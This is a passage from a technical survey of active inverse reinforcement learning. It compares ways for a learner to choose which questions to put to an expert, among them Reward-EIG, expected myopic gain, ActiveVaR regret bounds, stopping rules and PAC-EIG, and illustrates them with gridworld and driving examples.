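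This happens because the average in the denominator includes the reward that produced the answer. That reward usually explains the answer well, so it makes the average too high and the ratio too low. Including it also limits the estimate, because the average can't be less than 1/M times the numerator and so no log-ratio can exceed log M. With 20 samples, the limit is 4.3 bits. A single choice among five actions can't give more than 2.3 bits, so the limit matters only for demonstrations. It affects the most informative demonstrations most, since two that provide 5 and 8 bits would both have estimates of at most 4.3.

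Drawing fresh rewards for the denominator removes the ceiling but biases the estimate upwards, because the logarithm of a noisy average is on average too low. *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* (2017) explains that this bias remains for any finite number of fresh rewards (the inner samples), however many answers (the outer samples) the program simulates. According to Rainforth and colleagues, the mean squared error for most problems falls no faster than the total number of samples to the power −2/3, so cutting it to a tenth takes about 32 times as much computation, compared with ten times for an ordinary average. They also describe a 2022 method by Goda and colleagues that removes the bias completely by randomising the number of inner samples.

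More samples can't make up for a bad posterior. Bajgar and colleagues showed this in August 2026 by testing Reward-EIG with three ways of computing the posterior on the same kind of 8×8 grid. Their new method, QVIRL, learns an approximate distribution over Q-values and did nearly as well as slow, accurate sampling. With a faster approximation that Chan and van der Schaar published in 2021, learning stalled after ten queries. In a separate test, this older method's 90% intervals contained the true reward only 52% of the time. An overconfident learner's sampled rewards all predict much the same behaviour, so the expected information gain is small for every query.

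### Why the units don't matter

The entropy of a continuous quantity depends on its units, which is awkward for reward because it has no natural units. If the penalty for mud is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, its differential entropy (the continuous version of entropy) is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. If we multiply every reward by 10, the range becomes 0 to 100 and the entropy 6.64 bits. If we instead divide every reward by 100, the range becomes 0 to 0.1 and the entropy −3.32 bits, even though the learner knows the same thing in all three cases.

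Differences in entropy don't have this problem when only the scale changes. An answer that rules out the upper half of the range lowers the entropy by 1 bit in any units. If we describe mud by the logarithm of its penalty, the drop from a particular answer can change, but the expected drop stays the same. Changing the description multiplies the densities before and after the answer by the same factor at each point, so the factor cancels in P(r|A)/P(r). The bottom form of the EIG shows this more clearly, because it contains only the probabilities of the expert's actions.

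(The expert's behaviour must of course stay the same. If we multiply the rewards by ten, we must also divide β by ten.)

The same argument lets the learner work with Q-values throughout. In a discounted decision process with known dynamics, each reward function has exactly one optimal Q-function, and the learner can recover the reward by rearranging the earlier formula for Q*. So an answer gives exactly as much information about the whole Q-function as about the reward. This doesn't justify the earlier rule of asking wherever the Q-values are most uncertain, because that rule doesn't account for how much of the uncertainty an answer would remove, which the EIG measures.

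Bajgar and colleagues measure success at reward learning by the entropy of the final posterior. This value depends on the choice of units, so only differences between methods on the same grid are meaningful. Even these differences are approximate. On the 10×10 grid, the reward has 100 dimensions and their usual entropy estimate becomes unreliable, so they treat the posterior as a normal distribution.

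### Information that changes no decision

The main objection to Reward-EIG is that it counts every bit of information equally, whether or not the learner will ever use it. Lindley acknowledged this in 1956, saying that he meant his measure for experiments whose aim is to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach decisions.

The earlier pair of junctions shows how this approach can waste questions. Asking about lava has an EIG of 0.19 bits and asking about water 0.04, so the learner starts with lava, although it already knows that mud is better. If the gap between mud and lava is really 2, the expert will nearly always choose mud, and the learner will ask about lava seven times before the EIG of that question drops below 0.04. None of those answers changes what the apprentice does, but a single answer about water could.

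Rossa, Phillips and Rainforth (2026) give the most general form of the objection in *Action-BED*. They prove that choosing experiments to reduce any standard measure of uncertainty is equivalent to preparing for some later decision with some loss. For EIG, the decision is to state a probability distribution over the unknown, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the truth. This is the right loss for a scientist who will publish the distribution, but a robot at a fork only has to pick a path, and being uncertain about lava does not matter if the robot never goes near any.

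Rossa and colleagues propose training the rule that chooses experiments together with the rule that makes the final decision, so that the program minimises the expected loss directly. This also avoids the nested averages. Their method often achieved a higher EIG than earlier methods designed to maximise EIG, even when they trained it for a different loss. They studied experimental design in general, so this is only indirect evidence about IRL, but it suggests that part of the trouble with EIG in practice is that it's hard to optimise.

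The objection is weaker than it first looks, because a Boltzmann-rational expert's choices reveal very little about how large a big gap is. If the learner thought that mud was better than lava by either 2 or 20, the expert would choose mud at least 98% of the time in both cases. The EIG would be only 0.009 bits, so the learner would ask about water first. Similarly, in the example that Bajgar and colleagues built against policy entropy, where one state is settled and the other is open, the EIG is about 0.085 bits in the open state and 0.00015 in the settled one, so Reward-EIG picks the useful question. It wastes questions mainly where the best action is clear to the learner but the gap is small enough that the expert sometimes gets it wrong.

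How much this hurts performance depends on the task. In the 2025 experiments, Reward-EIG also reduced regret well when the agent could start in any cell. It fell behind when the agent could start in only two cells, which meant that much of the grid mattered little for what the apprentice needed to do.

### When the details are worth having

Sometimes the extra detail about the reward is itself the goal. A biologist studying what motivates a mouse has no apprentice policy to improve, but would still learn something from a precise estimate of how bad the mouse finds something it already avoids.

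The details also matter if the learner must act elsewhere. Suppose it moves to a new board where the mud route is closed, and it must choose between lava and a detour whose value is 1 less than that of the mud route. Lava is better if the gap between mud and lava is 0.2, and the detour is better if the gap is 2. The seven answers about lava, which were useless on the old board, have raised the probability that the gap is 2 to 0.97. The learner can therefore take the detour with some confidence, whereas it would have to guess if it had asked only about decisions on the old board.

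In November 2026, Villin and colleagues studied this case with a learner that chooses which environment the expert should demonstrate in. It chooses environments to gain information about the reward, giving more weight to the parts that affect how well a policy will do across a given set of environments. In their experiments, the learner needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the baselines to learn an equally transferable reward. It had no advantage when all the environments provided the same information about the reward.

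This is good evidence that information about the reward is valuable for transfer, but it doesn't fully justify using Reward-EIG in a single environment. Some ambiguity remains there however many questions the learner asks, so the learner could reduce every score to zero and still choose badly on the next board.

A learner that knows its task can use the EIG about something other than the reward. Rainforth and colleagues point out that one can define the EIG for almost any unknown, including predictions about the future. Bajgar and colleagues' PAC-EIG measures it for the regret of the apprentice's actions.

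## Asking where the learned policy stands to gain or lose most

An expert's answer improves the learner's policy only if it changes that policy. Two acquisition functions older than Reward-EIG build on this. Expected myopic gain (2010) is the extra return the learner expects to earn after one more answer. ActiveVaR (2018) estimates how much return the learned policy could be losing from each state. Expected myopic gain takes far more computation because the learner has to work out a new policy for every possible answer. ActiveVaR doesn't do this, so it can choose to query a state where an answer would help little.

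### Expected myopic gain

Cohn, Maxim and colleagues introduced the idea in *Selecting Operator Queries using Expected Myopic Gain* (2010), for a robot whose human operator is too busy to supervise it constantly. "Myopic" means that the robot plans only one question ahead. The robot asked for facts about the task, such as the reward in some state. In *Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents* (2011), Cohn, Durfee and Singh adapted the method to ask what the operator would do in a state. People can answer this kind of question more naturally, but the answer reveals the reward only indirectly.

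The learner scores a state like this:

1. List the actions the expert might take there, and compute the probability of each from the reward posterior.
2. For each action, update the posterior as if the expert had given that answer.
3. Find the best policy for the updated posterior.
4. Compute how much better it is than the current policy, judging both by the updated posterior.
5. Average these improvements, weighting each by the probability of the answer.

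In symbols,

$$\mathrm{EMG}(s) = \sum_a P(a \mid s, D)\,\Big[V_{D,a}^{\pi_a}(s_c) - V_{D,a}^{\pi}(s_c)\Big]$$

where s_c is the state the agent is in now, π is the current apprentice policy, and π_a is the policy it would adopt after answer a. V with the subscript D,a is the expected return under the posterior after that answer.

At the earlier fork, the penalty for mud is 1 or 3 with equal probability, and β = 2. Going round is worth 7.02 and going straight is worth 7 on average, so the apprentice goes round. If the expert also goes round, the apprentice keeps its route and gains nothing. If the expert goes straight, the probability that the penalty is 1 rises to 0.88, going straight becomes worth about 7.76, and the apprentice gains 0.74 by switching. The expert's two choices are about equally likely, so the expected gain is 0.37.

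Step 4 uses the updated posterior for both policies because an answer can be bad news. Suppose the learner starts out 60% sure that mud costs 1. It plans to go straight and expects a return of 7.2. If the expert goes round, the learner switches and now expects 7.02, which looks like a loss. But the old plan is worth only about 6.3 under the new posterior, so the answer has really gained the learner about 0.7. (Averaged over all the answers, comparing with the old expectation of 7.2 would give the same score. It would only make some of the individual gains negative.)

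Expected myopic gain also works at the two junctions where Reward-EIG wasted its questions. At the junction between mud and lava, the learner prefers mud whatever the expert answers, so the expected gain is exactly zero. At the junction between mud and water, the gap is 0.25 and the learner can't tell which is better. Guessing loses 0.125 on average and following one answer from the expert loses 0.094, so the expected gain from asking is about 0.03.

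These scores are in units of reward, so the learner can compare them with the penalty for interrupting the expert, which it couldn't do with a score in bits. Under the 2010 rule, the learner asks only if the gain is larger than the penalty.

Cohn and colleagues first tested the rule in 2010 on a grid of nine cells with unknown rewards, where the learner could ask for the reward of one cell. The rule's question raised the agent's return by 1.23 on average, compared with 0.85 for a random question. The best single question to ask every time, chosen with hindsight, would have raised it by 1.34. The rule did well because it asked about one of two cells, and every path to the goal passes through at least one of them.

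### Planning for the average reward

Step 3 calls for the best policy under a whole distribution of rewards, which sounds much harder than ordinary planning. It isn't, because of the 2007 result described earlier: the policy that does best on average over the posterior is the optimal policy for the average reward. In symbols,

$$\mathbb{E}_{r}\big[V_r^{\pi}(s)\big] = \sum_{s',a'} d(s',a')\, \mathbb{E}[r(s',a')] = V_{\bar r}^{\pi}(s)$$

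Here r̄ is the average reward function, and d(s′,a′) is the discounted number of times that policy π takes action a′ in state s′, starting from s. So the learner solves one ordinary planning problem for each possible answer. Scoring every cell once on a grid with 441 cells and four actions still takes 1,764 planning problems.

The learner should plan for the average of the possible reward functions, which can differ from the reward function given by the average parameters. Suppose it knows that a corridor has a goal at one end and considers both ends equally likely. The average position of the goal is the middle of the corridor, where there is certainly no goal. The average reward function puts half the goal's reward at each end. Cohn and colleagues pointed out in 2011 that averaging the parameters is safe only when the reward is a linear function of them.

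If the dynamics are also uncertain, the visit counts vary too, and the argument no longer holds in most tasks. Cohn and colleagues still used the average as an approximation in 2010 and found that it generally worked well in small tests.

### The puddle world at four discounts

In 2011, Cohn and colleagues compared expected myopic gain with policy entropy and with random questions, on a 21×21 version of the puddle world from the 2009 paper. Two regions gave reward that faded with distance. Each could be a goal or a puddle, and its centre could be in any of 25 places, so there were 2,500 possible reward functions. The agent always started in the same cell, and regret was measured only from that cell. The learner asked five questions, and the simulated expert never made a mistake.

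They repeated the test with four discount factors, which determine how far ahead the agent has reason to look.

| Discount | Weight of a reward ten steps away | Expected myopic gain compared with policy entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0000001 | Better throughout; policy entropy about the same as random |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | Better on the first question and on questions 2 to 4 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | Better on the first question, worse on questions 4 and 5 |
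| 0.999 | 0.99 | Better again |

At a discount of 0.2, almost nothing matters except the first few steps. Expected myopic gain kept the questions close to the start, while policy entropy sent them wherever the expert's behaviour was most uncertain, including places the agent had no reason to care about. (The regret was below 0.001 for every method at this discount, so the advantage was consistent but tiny.)

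As expected, the advantage of expected myopic gain over policy entropy shrank at a discount factor of 0.99, where distant states matter more. Surprisingly, it returned at 0.999. Cohn and colleagues found the reason in the questions each method selected. At 0.999, the penalty for brushing past a puddle is negligible next to the reward for staying near the goal indefinitely. Expected myopic gain therefore favoured questions that located the goal, while policy entropy divided its questions evenly between the goal and the puddle. At 0.99, both mattered, and policy entropy's even spread had produced a better policy by the fourth answer.

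The result at a discount of 0.99 is consistent with the theory. Expected myopic gain chose the best first question at all four discounts, as it must if the learner's model is right, but it isn't guaranteed to choose the best set of five questions.

### Driving with limited time to choose

The puddle world was small enough for the learner to score every cell. For a harder test, Cohn and colleagues used a simulated highway with an infinite number of states, since each of the other cars kept a constant speed drawn at random from a continuous range. The learner knew the penalty for driving on the shoulder but had to work out the expert's penalties for colliding with, tailgating or trailing another car, from 1,000 possible combinations. It couldn't score every state, so it scored a random sample and picked the best.

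Policy entropy scored a state about 200 times faster than expected myopic gain. With less than about three seconds to choose a single question, policy entropy found a better one because it could score more candidates. Given more time, expected myopic gain found the better question, while policy entropy did not improve.

Cohn and colleagues proposed a hybrid of the two scores. The learner draws 16 states, ranks them by policy entropy, and computes the expected myopic gain of the top few for as long as time allows. For a single question, the hybrid matched or beat either score alone at every time limit. They then let the learner ask up to seven questions in a row, with about two seconds to choose each one. In that time, policy entropy could score 400 candidates and expected myopic gain only two. Policy entropy did better than expected myopic gain, and the hybrid, which computed the gain for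 the top two of 16, beat both. When they allowed expected myopic gain four candidates and twice the time, it beat the hybrid too, except on the first two questions.

A state where the expert's action is certain can't have a positive expected gain. Policy entropy can rule out such states with little computation, but it doesn't show which of the remaining states matter.

### Why the best question can be a poor start

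In 2010, Cohn and colleagues proved that expected myopic gain selects the best possible question when the learner may ask exactly one question and then follows a fixed policy forever. A learner in the active loop usually asks many questions, in which case the rule may not select the best one.

Suppose that, at the fork, the learner is already 90% sure that the penalty for mud is 1, with β still at 2. The apprentice goes straight. If the learner asks once and the expert goes round, the learner's belief drops to about 55%, and going straight is still slightly better. No single answer changes what the apprentice does, so the expected myopic gain is zero. But if the learner asks twice and the expert goes round both times, the belief drops to about 15% and the apprentice should switch to going round. Weighted by the small probability of this happening, the expected gain from asking two questions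 at the fork is about 0.066.

Now suppose the learner has two questions left, and the agent will also have to pass a junction where the gap is 0.25 and the learner considers either path equally likely to be better. One answer there is worth 0.03, as before. A second adds nothing, because it either confirms the choice or makes the two paths equally likely again. A learner using expected myopic gain asks at this junction first, since the fork scores zero. After that, every question scores zero, and the learner finishes with a gain of 0.03, less than half of what it could have gained by asking twice at the fork. If it stops asking when no gain exceeds the cost of a question, it stops with a 10% chance that the apprentice is taking the wrong path through the mud.

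The complete solution is to plan the whole sequence of questions, including what to ask after each possible answer. This is a sequential decision problem whose states are the learner's beliefs, and it is intractable except in very small cases. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) mentions this approach but uses the one-step rule, as most work does. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) warns that one-step calculations may give a very limited view of what an action could teach the learner.

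Researchers still use the one-step rule. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023) applies it to questions about which of two actions is better. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses it to decide when an assistant should ask what the user meant. It also accounts for the chance that the user will correct a wrong action afterwards, which lowers the expected loss from acting without asking.

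Cohn addressed the computation in his doctoral thesis, *Maximizing Expected Value of Information in Decision Problems* (2016). He proved that if the learner can ask one question of any kind, with at most k possible answers, the best question asks the user to choose between certain ways for the agent to behave. The learner can therefore first find the choice that would be most valuable to resolve, then look for an available question that helps resolve it. In his experiments, this method selected a nearly optimal question when the available questions were varied and included some valuable ones.

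### A bound on the apprentice's regret

Expected myopic gain can miss a possible loss. It is zero at the fork where the learner is 90% sure, even though there is a 10% chance that the apprentice is losing about 1 there. ActiveVaR is based on the possible loss itself.

The learner can't compute the apprentice's true regret, because it doesn't know the true reward. It can, however, compute what the regret would be under each reward it has sampled from the posterior. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a bound. For each sampled reward, the learner finds the return of the optimal policy and subtracts the return of the apprentice policy. It then sorts the results and reads off a high quantile, the Value-at-Risk:

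$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(Z) = \inf\{z : P(Z \le z) \ge \alpha\}$$

where Z is the regret and α is usually 0.9 or more. With 1,000 samples and α = 0.95, the obvious estimate is the 950th regret in the sorted list. That estimate is too low about half the time, because the samples are random. Brown and Niekum therefore move further up the list, to position

$$k = \left\lceil N\alpha + z_{1-\delta}\sqrt{N\alpha(1-\alpha)} - \tfrac12 \right\rceil$$

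where N is the number of samples and z is 1.645 for 95% confidence (δ = 0.05). With 1,000 samples this is the 961st regret, and with 100 it is the 99th. The two percentages are easy to confuse. The 0.95 quantile allows for the learner's ignorance of the reward, while the 95% confidence allows only for its having a limited number of samples.

Brown and Niekum tested the bound on 200 random 9×9 grids, with the reward weights scaled so that their absolute values added up to 1. The bound was at least as large as the true regret 98% of the time. It averaged 0.94 after one demonstration, 0.25 after five and 0.13 after nine. Syed and Schapire's older bound, from 2008, would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94.

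That comparison is a little unfair to the older bound, which doesn't use a posterior and so isn't affected by a bad one. Brown and Niekum showed how a bad posterior affects the new bound, using an expert who acted at random 20% of the time. With β between about 1 and 10, the new bound stayed accurate. With β at 50, the learner treated the expert's random actions as real preferences, and the bound was often below the true regret.

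Relying on the posterior also helps rank policies correctly, which they illustrated with three ways of driving. After one demonstration of safe driving, the bound was 0.85 for a policy that avoided other cars, 1.09 for one that ignored them and 2.44 for one that tried to hit them. A worst-case bound over every possible reward wrongly ranked the safe policy worst, because that policy kept to the right-hand lane while the demonstrator had changed lanes at random. The worst-case reward depended only on lanes, and the posterior gives such a reward little weight.

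### ActiveVaR

Brown and colleagues made the bound into an acquisition function in 2018 by computing it separately for every state:

1. Sample rewards from the posterior.
2. Take the most probable reward and find its optimal policy, which serves as the apprentice policy.
3. For each state and each sampled reward, compute the apprentice's regret from that state onwards.
4. Ask the expert what to do in the state where the 0.95 quantile of the regret is highest.
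5. Update the posterior, and stop if the highest quantile is now below a threshold ε.

Sampling the posterior already produces the optimal values used in step 3, so the only new computation is evaluating one policy under each sampled reward. The learner does not have to simulate an answer and re-plan.

At the fork where the learner is 90% sure that the penalty for mud is 1, the 0.95 quantile of the regret is about 1.02, which is the loss from going straight if the penalty is really 3. At the junction with a gap of 0.25, the quantile is 0.25. A learner using ActiveVaR therefore asks at the fork, which is the right place to begin. At the junction between mud and lava, the apprentice is certainly right, so the regret is zero and the learner doesn't ask.

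Brown and colleagues give an example in which policy entropy and ActiveVaR disagree. Their small grid has cells of several colours, each with an unknown reward. After one demonstration, both scores select the cell in the bottom right corner. Policy entropy then selects another cell next to a blue one, and ActiveVaR selects a cell next to a yellow one. The agent can't avoid blue from anywhere on the right-hand side, so knowing how bad blue is would not help it there.

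They compared the two scores with random questions on 8×8 grids. Each cell had 48 random features, and the reward was a weighted sum of these with unknown weights. ActiveVaR reduced the regret fastest. But with 48 unknown weights and only 64 cells, the learner can gain information from nearly any cell, which makes random questions more informative. In a related test, the expert criticised the robot's own attempts, and ActiveVaR did only modestly better than random choice. Brown and colleagues attributed this to the dense features.

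So they built grids with few features and few informative starting states, where a random query would usually miss the informative states. ActiveVaR's advantage over random querying was much larger there. On a similar grid with a barrier, where the agent could start anywhere, random querying needed 3.45 times as many demonstrations as ActiveVaR to bring the worst regret from any state below 0.01. This is the most favourable figure for ActiveVaR, but the grid was designed to show the method's strength, and the method directly targets the measure of success used. The result is better evidence that ActiveVaR can find rare, important states than of how many demonstrations it would save on a typical task.

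Trinh, Chen and Brown later measured the saving in less extreme conditions in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They ran a gridworld and a driving task until the learner was confident enough to stop. The learner needed answers in about 13% fewer states when ActiveVaR chose them than when they were chosen at random. In August 2026, Bajgar and colleagues found that ActiveVaR clearly beat random querying in Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing.

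None of these studies tested expected myopic gain, so they can't show whether ActiveVaR performs much worse because it ignores the possible answers.

### Deciding when to stop

A bound on regret provides a natural stopping point that policy entropy lacks, because the number of bits of uncertainty about the expert is a poor guide to how well the apprentice will do. Brown and Niekum had already proposed in *Toward Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Robot Learning from Demonstration* (2017) that a robot should accept demonstrations until the bound on its regret falls below a limit set by the user. In their example on a small grid, three demonstrations were available. The bound was below 0.0074 after two, and the third would have taught the robot nothing new about the reward. With a worst-case bound, the robot needed all three.

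The limit is hard to choose because few people know what a regret of 0.3 means. Brown and colleagues suggested in 2018 dividing the regret by the optimal return, so that the user can ask for a policy within, say, 5% of the best. But adding a constant to every reward changes this percentage, even though it doesn't change the best policy in a task that never ends. With a discount factor of 0.9, adding 1 to every reward adds 10 to every return. If the optimal return was 2, it becomes 12, and a regret of 1 drops from 50% of the optimal return to about 8%.

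Trinh and colleagues fixed this in 2022 by dividing by the difference between the optimal return and the return of a policy that acts at random:

$$\text{normalised regret} = \frac{V^* - V^{\text{apprentice}}}{V^* - V^{\text{random}}}$$

A value of 0 means the apprentice is optimal, and 1 means it does no better than chance. Adding a constant raises all three returns equally, so it cancels.

They also applied the bound to the policy as a whole, averaged over the starting states, while ActiveVaR's stopping rule checks one state at a time. The difference can be large. Suppose there are 20 equally likely starting cells, each with its own hazard and a 4% chance that the apprentice loses 10 there. The 0.95 quantile of the regret is zero in every cell, so ActiveVaR stops querying. Yet if the hazards are independent, there is a 56% chance that the apprentice is making at least one of these mistakes.

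Both rules ignore losses that are too improbable to affect the quantile. If the learner is 96% sure that lava is harmless, the 0.95 quantile of the regret from walking over it is zero, however harmful lava is in the other 4% of cases. Brown and Niekum suggested in 2017 that conditional Value-at-Risk, which averages the losses beyond the quantile, could replace it.

Trinh and colleagues compared their stopping rule, which uses a regret bound, with two simpler rules in four simulated tasks. The first stops when the learned policy hasn't changed for several demonstrations. It often stopped too early, because a run of similar demonstrations can also leave the policy unchanged. The second holds back some demonstrations and stops when the policy predicts them all correctly. It was about as accurate as the regret-bound rule, but the regret-bound rule needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations in the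 gridworld and driving tasks. In tests with some suboptimal demonstrations, the regret-bound rule wrongly declared success less than 5% of the time until about 20% of the demonstrations were suboptimal.

Eleven people then tested the method by teaching the simulated robot with demonstrations they chose themselves. The learner stopped after seeing about a quarter of the states, while the simpler rules needed between 45% and 69%. The participants rated the resulting policies slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.

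In this study, people's demonstrations met the stopping threshold with over 60% fewer states than randomly chosen demonstrations needed to meet the same threshold in simulation. Trinh and colleagues suspect that people picked informative examples without being asked to. The reduction from active queries was much smaller, at 13%, but the two figures come from different experiments and nobody compared the methods directly. At least on small, visible grids, people may be better at choosing what to demonstrate than proponents of active learning usually assume.

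### When the regret comes from a later decision

ActiveVaR scores a state by all the regret that follows from it, including regret from decisions the agent makes later. In 2025, Bajgar and colleagues built an example in which this leads the learner to ask the wrong question.

The agent first makes a minor decision, worth +2 or −2. Whatever it chooses, it then makes a major decision, worth +10 or −10, and the episode ends. The learner knows these values but not which action has which sign, and all combinations are equally likely. The discount factor is 0.9, and the apprentice always takes the same action in the same state.

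A wrong choice in the minor decision loses 4 and a wrong choice in the major one loses 20. The regret starting from the major decision is therefore 0 or 20 with equal probability, and its 0.9 quantile is 20. An agent starting from the minor decision still has to make the major one, where a mistake counts for 0.9 × 20 = 18. Its regret is 0, 4, 18 or 22, each with probability 1/4. The 0.9 quantile is 22, which is higher than 20, so the learner asks about the minor decision.

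To see what this costs, suppose the agent is equally likely to start at either decision and the expert answers correctly.

| | Expected regret from the minor decision | Expected regret from the major decision | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any question | 11 | 10 | 10.5 |
| After asking about the minor decision | 9 | 10 | 9.5 |
| After asking about the major decision | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The question that ActiveVaR selects reduces the expected regret by 1, while the other question would have reduced it by 9.5. (The paper gives the starting value as 6 + 10γ, but its terms add up to 6 + 5γ, which is 10.5 here.) A learner using expected myopic gain would have asked about the major decision, because it compares the value of the two answers.

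Once the learner knows the right action in the minor decision, the 0.9 quantile from there drops to 18, and the learner queries the expert about the major decision next. Both queries are useful, but they come in the wrong order. If two minor decisions came before the major one, the learner would settle both first, which is serious if the budget runs out before it reaches the major one. The problem disappears if the expert continues to the end of the episode after each query, because a demonstration from the minor decision then includes the major one.

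Bajgar and colleagues also point out that the problem is easily fixed by using immediate regret, the value lost by one action if all later actions are optimal. Its 0.9 quantile is 4 for the minor decision and 20 for the major one, so the learner correctly asks about the major decision first. They call their example a possible conceptual objection but still consider ActiveVaR "a strong option", and their experiments support this view.

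## Guarantees on the number of questions, and a test of the criteria

None of the rules so far has a proven limit on the number of questions the learner may need. In *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Melo and Lopes (2013) proved one for a learner that chooses among a finite list of candidate rewards. In 2025, Bajgar and colleagues proved a limit that holds for any prior, for an acquisition function they call PAC-EIG. Their limit for a small grid is about 28 billion questions, so it shows only that the learner eventually finishes. In their experiments, a variant of PAC-EIG needed about 50 questions.

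### Splitting the candidates evenly

Melo and Lopes start from a finite list of rewards, one of which is the expert's. For each reward, the learner works out the best action in every state. A question about a state divides the list into groups of rewards that share the same best action there, and the expert's answer is evidence for one group. The best question divides the list evenly, as in the bisection method. Melo and Lopes adapted this idea from generalized binary search, an algorithm Nowak published in 2011 for yes-or-no questions.

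The learner scores each state by

$$W(s) = \max_a \sum_r p(r)\, h_r(s,a)$$

where p(r) is the current probability of reward r, and h is +1 if action a is best in state s under that reward and −1 if it isn't. If rewards with a total probability of q agree on the most popular action, W is 2q − 1. It equals 1 where all the candidates agree and gets lower as they disagree more, so the learner asks where W is lowest.

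At the earlier fork, going straight is better under half the probability and going round is better under the other half, so W is 0. At the junction between mud and lava, mud is better under every candidate reward, so W is 1 and the learner doesn't ask about it. However, W doesn't measure how much a mistake would lose. If the candidates are equally divided at a junction where the wrong path loses 0.01, W is 0 there too.

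Sometimes one reward is already much more likely than the others, and no state divides the list well. The learner then looks for two states whose best actions differ under that reward but match under each of the others. It asks about one of the two states at random, which tests the likely reward against all the others at once.

### A limit that grows slowly with the list

The expert in this model takes the best action with a fixed probability in each state and otherwise slips to one of the others, each equally likely. Unlike a Boltzmann-rational expert, it is as likely to make a disastrous mistake as a trivial one. The learner doesn't need to know the slip rate, but it must assume one higher than the truth. After t questions, the probability that the learner's favourite is wrong is then at most

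$$N(1-\lambda)^t$$

where N is the number of candidates. It follows that (1/λ) ln(N/δ) questions are enough to find the right reward with probability 1 − δ. With two actions, a true slip rate q and an assumed rate q̂, the constant is

$$\lambda = \frac14\,(1-2\hat q)\left(\frac{1-q}{1-\hat q} - \frac{q}{\hat q}\right)$$

provided that the candidates are varied enough for good questions to exist.

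In the peak-finding problem from 2009, the peak has 16 possible positions. If the expert answers wrongly 10% of the time and the learner assumes 20%, λ is about 0.094, and 62 questions are enough for 95% confidence, compared with four for a faultless expert. This limit grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so ten times as many would add only about 25 questions.

This problem also meets the theorem's main condition, which Melo and Lopes call "1-neighborly". The condition requires a path between any two states along which at most one candidate changes its recommendation at each step. Here, two neighbouring numbers have different best actions only if the peak lies between them, so exactly one candidate distinguishes each pair.

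Many IRL problems do not meet this condition. Melo and Lopes point out that it fails whenever the list is rich enough to produce every possible policy, and they expect choosing the questions to give only a negligible improvement in that case. Ties between actions can also make the limit infinite. For example, λ can be zero on a grid where north and east lead equally quickly to the goal. For tasks with ties, Melo and Lopes propose a learner that stops once it has found one good action in each state, though its guarantee is weaker.

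### Ten questions for 16,875 states

Melo and Lopes gave the learner 500 candidate rewards, always including the true one, and an expert who was right 90% of the time. On random problems with ten states, their method did slightly better than expected myopic gain and took far less computation. They left expected myopic gain out of the larger tests because it was too slow.

The other method compared was a 2011 rule by Judah and colleagues, which queries the expert at the state where the candidates' recommended actions have the highest entropy. The two methods performed almost equally with four or five actions, but the entropy rule did worse with ten.

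The learner identified the right reward after about ten questions in a driving task with 16,875 states, but needed about 20 in a maze with 900 states. Melo and Lopes suggest that the maze was harder because its reward was zero everywhere except at the goal, so many candidate rewards led to the same behaviour in most of the maze. The number of states matters little here because the learner only has to tell 500 candidate rewards apart. With five actions to choose from, four correct answers could in principle be enough.

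These results make the method look better than it would in practice, since a real learner can't be sure that the true reward is on its list. Melo and Lopes also didn't compare the method with random questions in these tests, so the results don't show how much the choice of question helped. The theorem doesn't cover the experiments, because the learner assumed the exact slip rate, and λ in the formula above is zero when q̂ equals q. This is a weakness of the proof, since a learner with the exact rate can still learn.

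They also tried asking for a state's reward instead of its best action. When only the goal had a reward, this worked poorly because nearly every answer was zero. With a reshaped reward that gave information throughout the grid, the learner converged very quickly, even when it chose which states to ask about at random.

### How PAC-EIG works

A policy is PAC ("probably approximately correct") if its regret is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Bajgar and colleagues designed PAC-EIG to reach such a policy by having the learner choose the question that gives the most information about where the apprentice policy might be making mistakes.

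For each state s and each alternative action a, the learner considers how much better a would be than the apprentice's own action π(s), if all later actions were optimal:

$$R(s,a) = \max\{0,\; Q^*(s,a) - Q^*(s,\pi(s))\}$$

It then reduces this number to one of three values:

$$E_{s,a} = \begin{cases} \text{correct} & \text{if } R(s,a) = 0\\ \text{approximately correct} & \text{if } 0 < R(s,a) < (1-\gamma)\varepsilon\\ \text{not correct} & \text{if } R(s,a) \ge (1-\gamma)\varepsilon \end{cases}$$

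PAC-EIG is the expected information gain about the whole table of these values. At the junction between mud and lava, the apprentice chooses mud, which is the right choice under every candidate reward, so the junction's entry is certain to be "correct" and the score is zero. At the fork where the learner is 90% sure of the penalty for mud, the score is about 0.19 bits, whereas expected myopic gain was zero.

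Bajgar and colleagues show that asking for information about the apprentice's total regret, which may seem simpler, can fail. Suppose one action is worth 0 and, of two others, one is worth +50 and the other −100, but the learner doesn't know which. An apprentice that maximises its average return takes the safe action, so its regret is certain to be 50. The learner has no information to gain about that regret and never asks. Comparing the apprentice's action with each alternative separately solves this, because the learner doesn't know which alternative is better.

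The middle value is there for the proof. With only two values, acceptable and unacceptable, the expert would behave almost identically whether the true regret was just below the threshold or just above it, so an answer might provide almost no information. The middle value keeps "correct" and "not correct" at least (1 − γ)ε apart, which guarantees a difference in the expert's behaviour.

A drawback of the three values is that the score takes little account of how large a mistake is. In the earlier example, when β = 2, the question about the minor decision (worth ±2) scores 0.996 bits and the question about the major one (worth ±10) scores 1 bit. Raising ε doesn't change either score, although Bajgar and colleagues suggest that a large enough ε would make the learner choose the major decision. Even if the minor mistake counts as "approximately correct", the score still includes the information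 that separates it from "correct".

### Estimating the score

The learner estimates PAC-EIG in nearly the same way as Reward-EIG. It computes the table of three-valued entries for each of its M samples of the optimal Q-values and groups the samples that have identical tables. It then simulates answers and averages the log-ratios as before, except that the numerator is the answer's probability averaged over the group containing the sample that produced it, rather than its probability under that sample alone.

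In symbols,

$$\widehat{\mathrm{PAC\text{-}EIG}}(s_0) = \frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\Big[\log p(\tau_i \mid E_i, s_0) - \log p(\tau_i \mid s_0)\Big]$$

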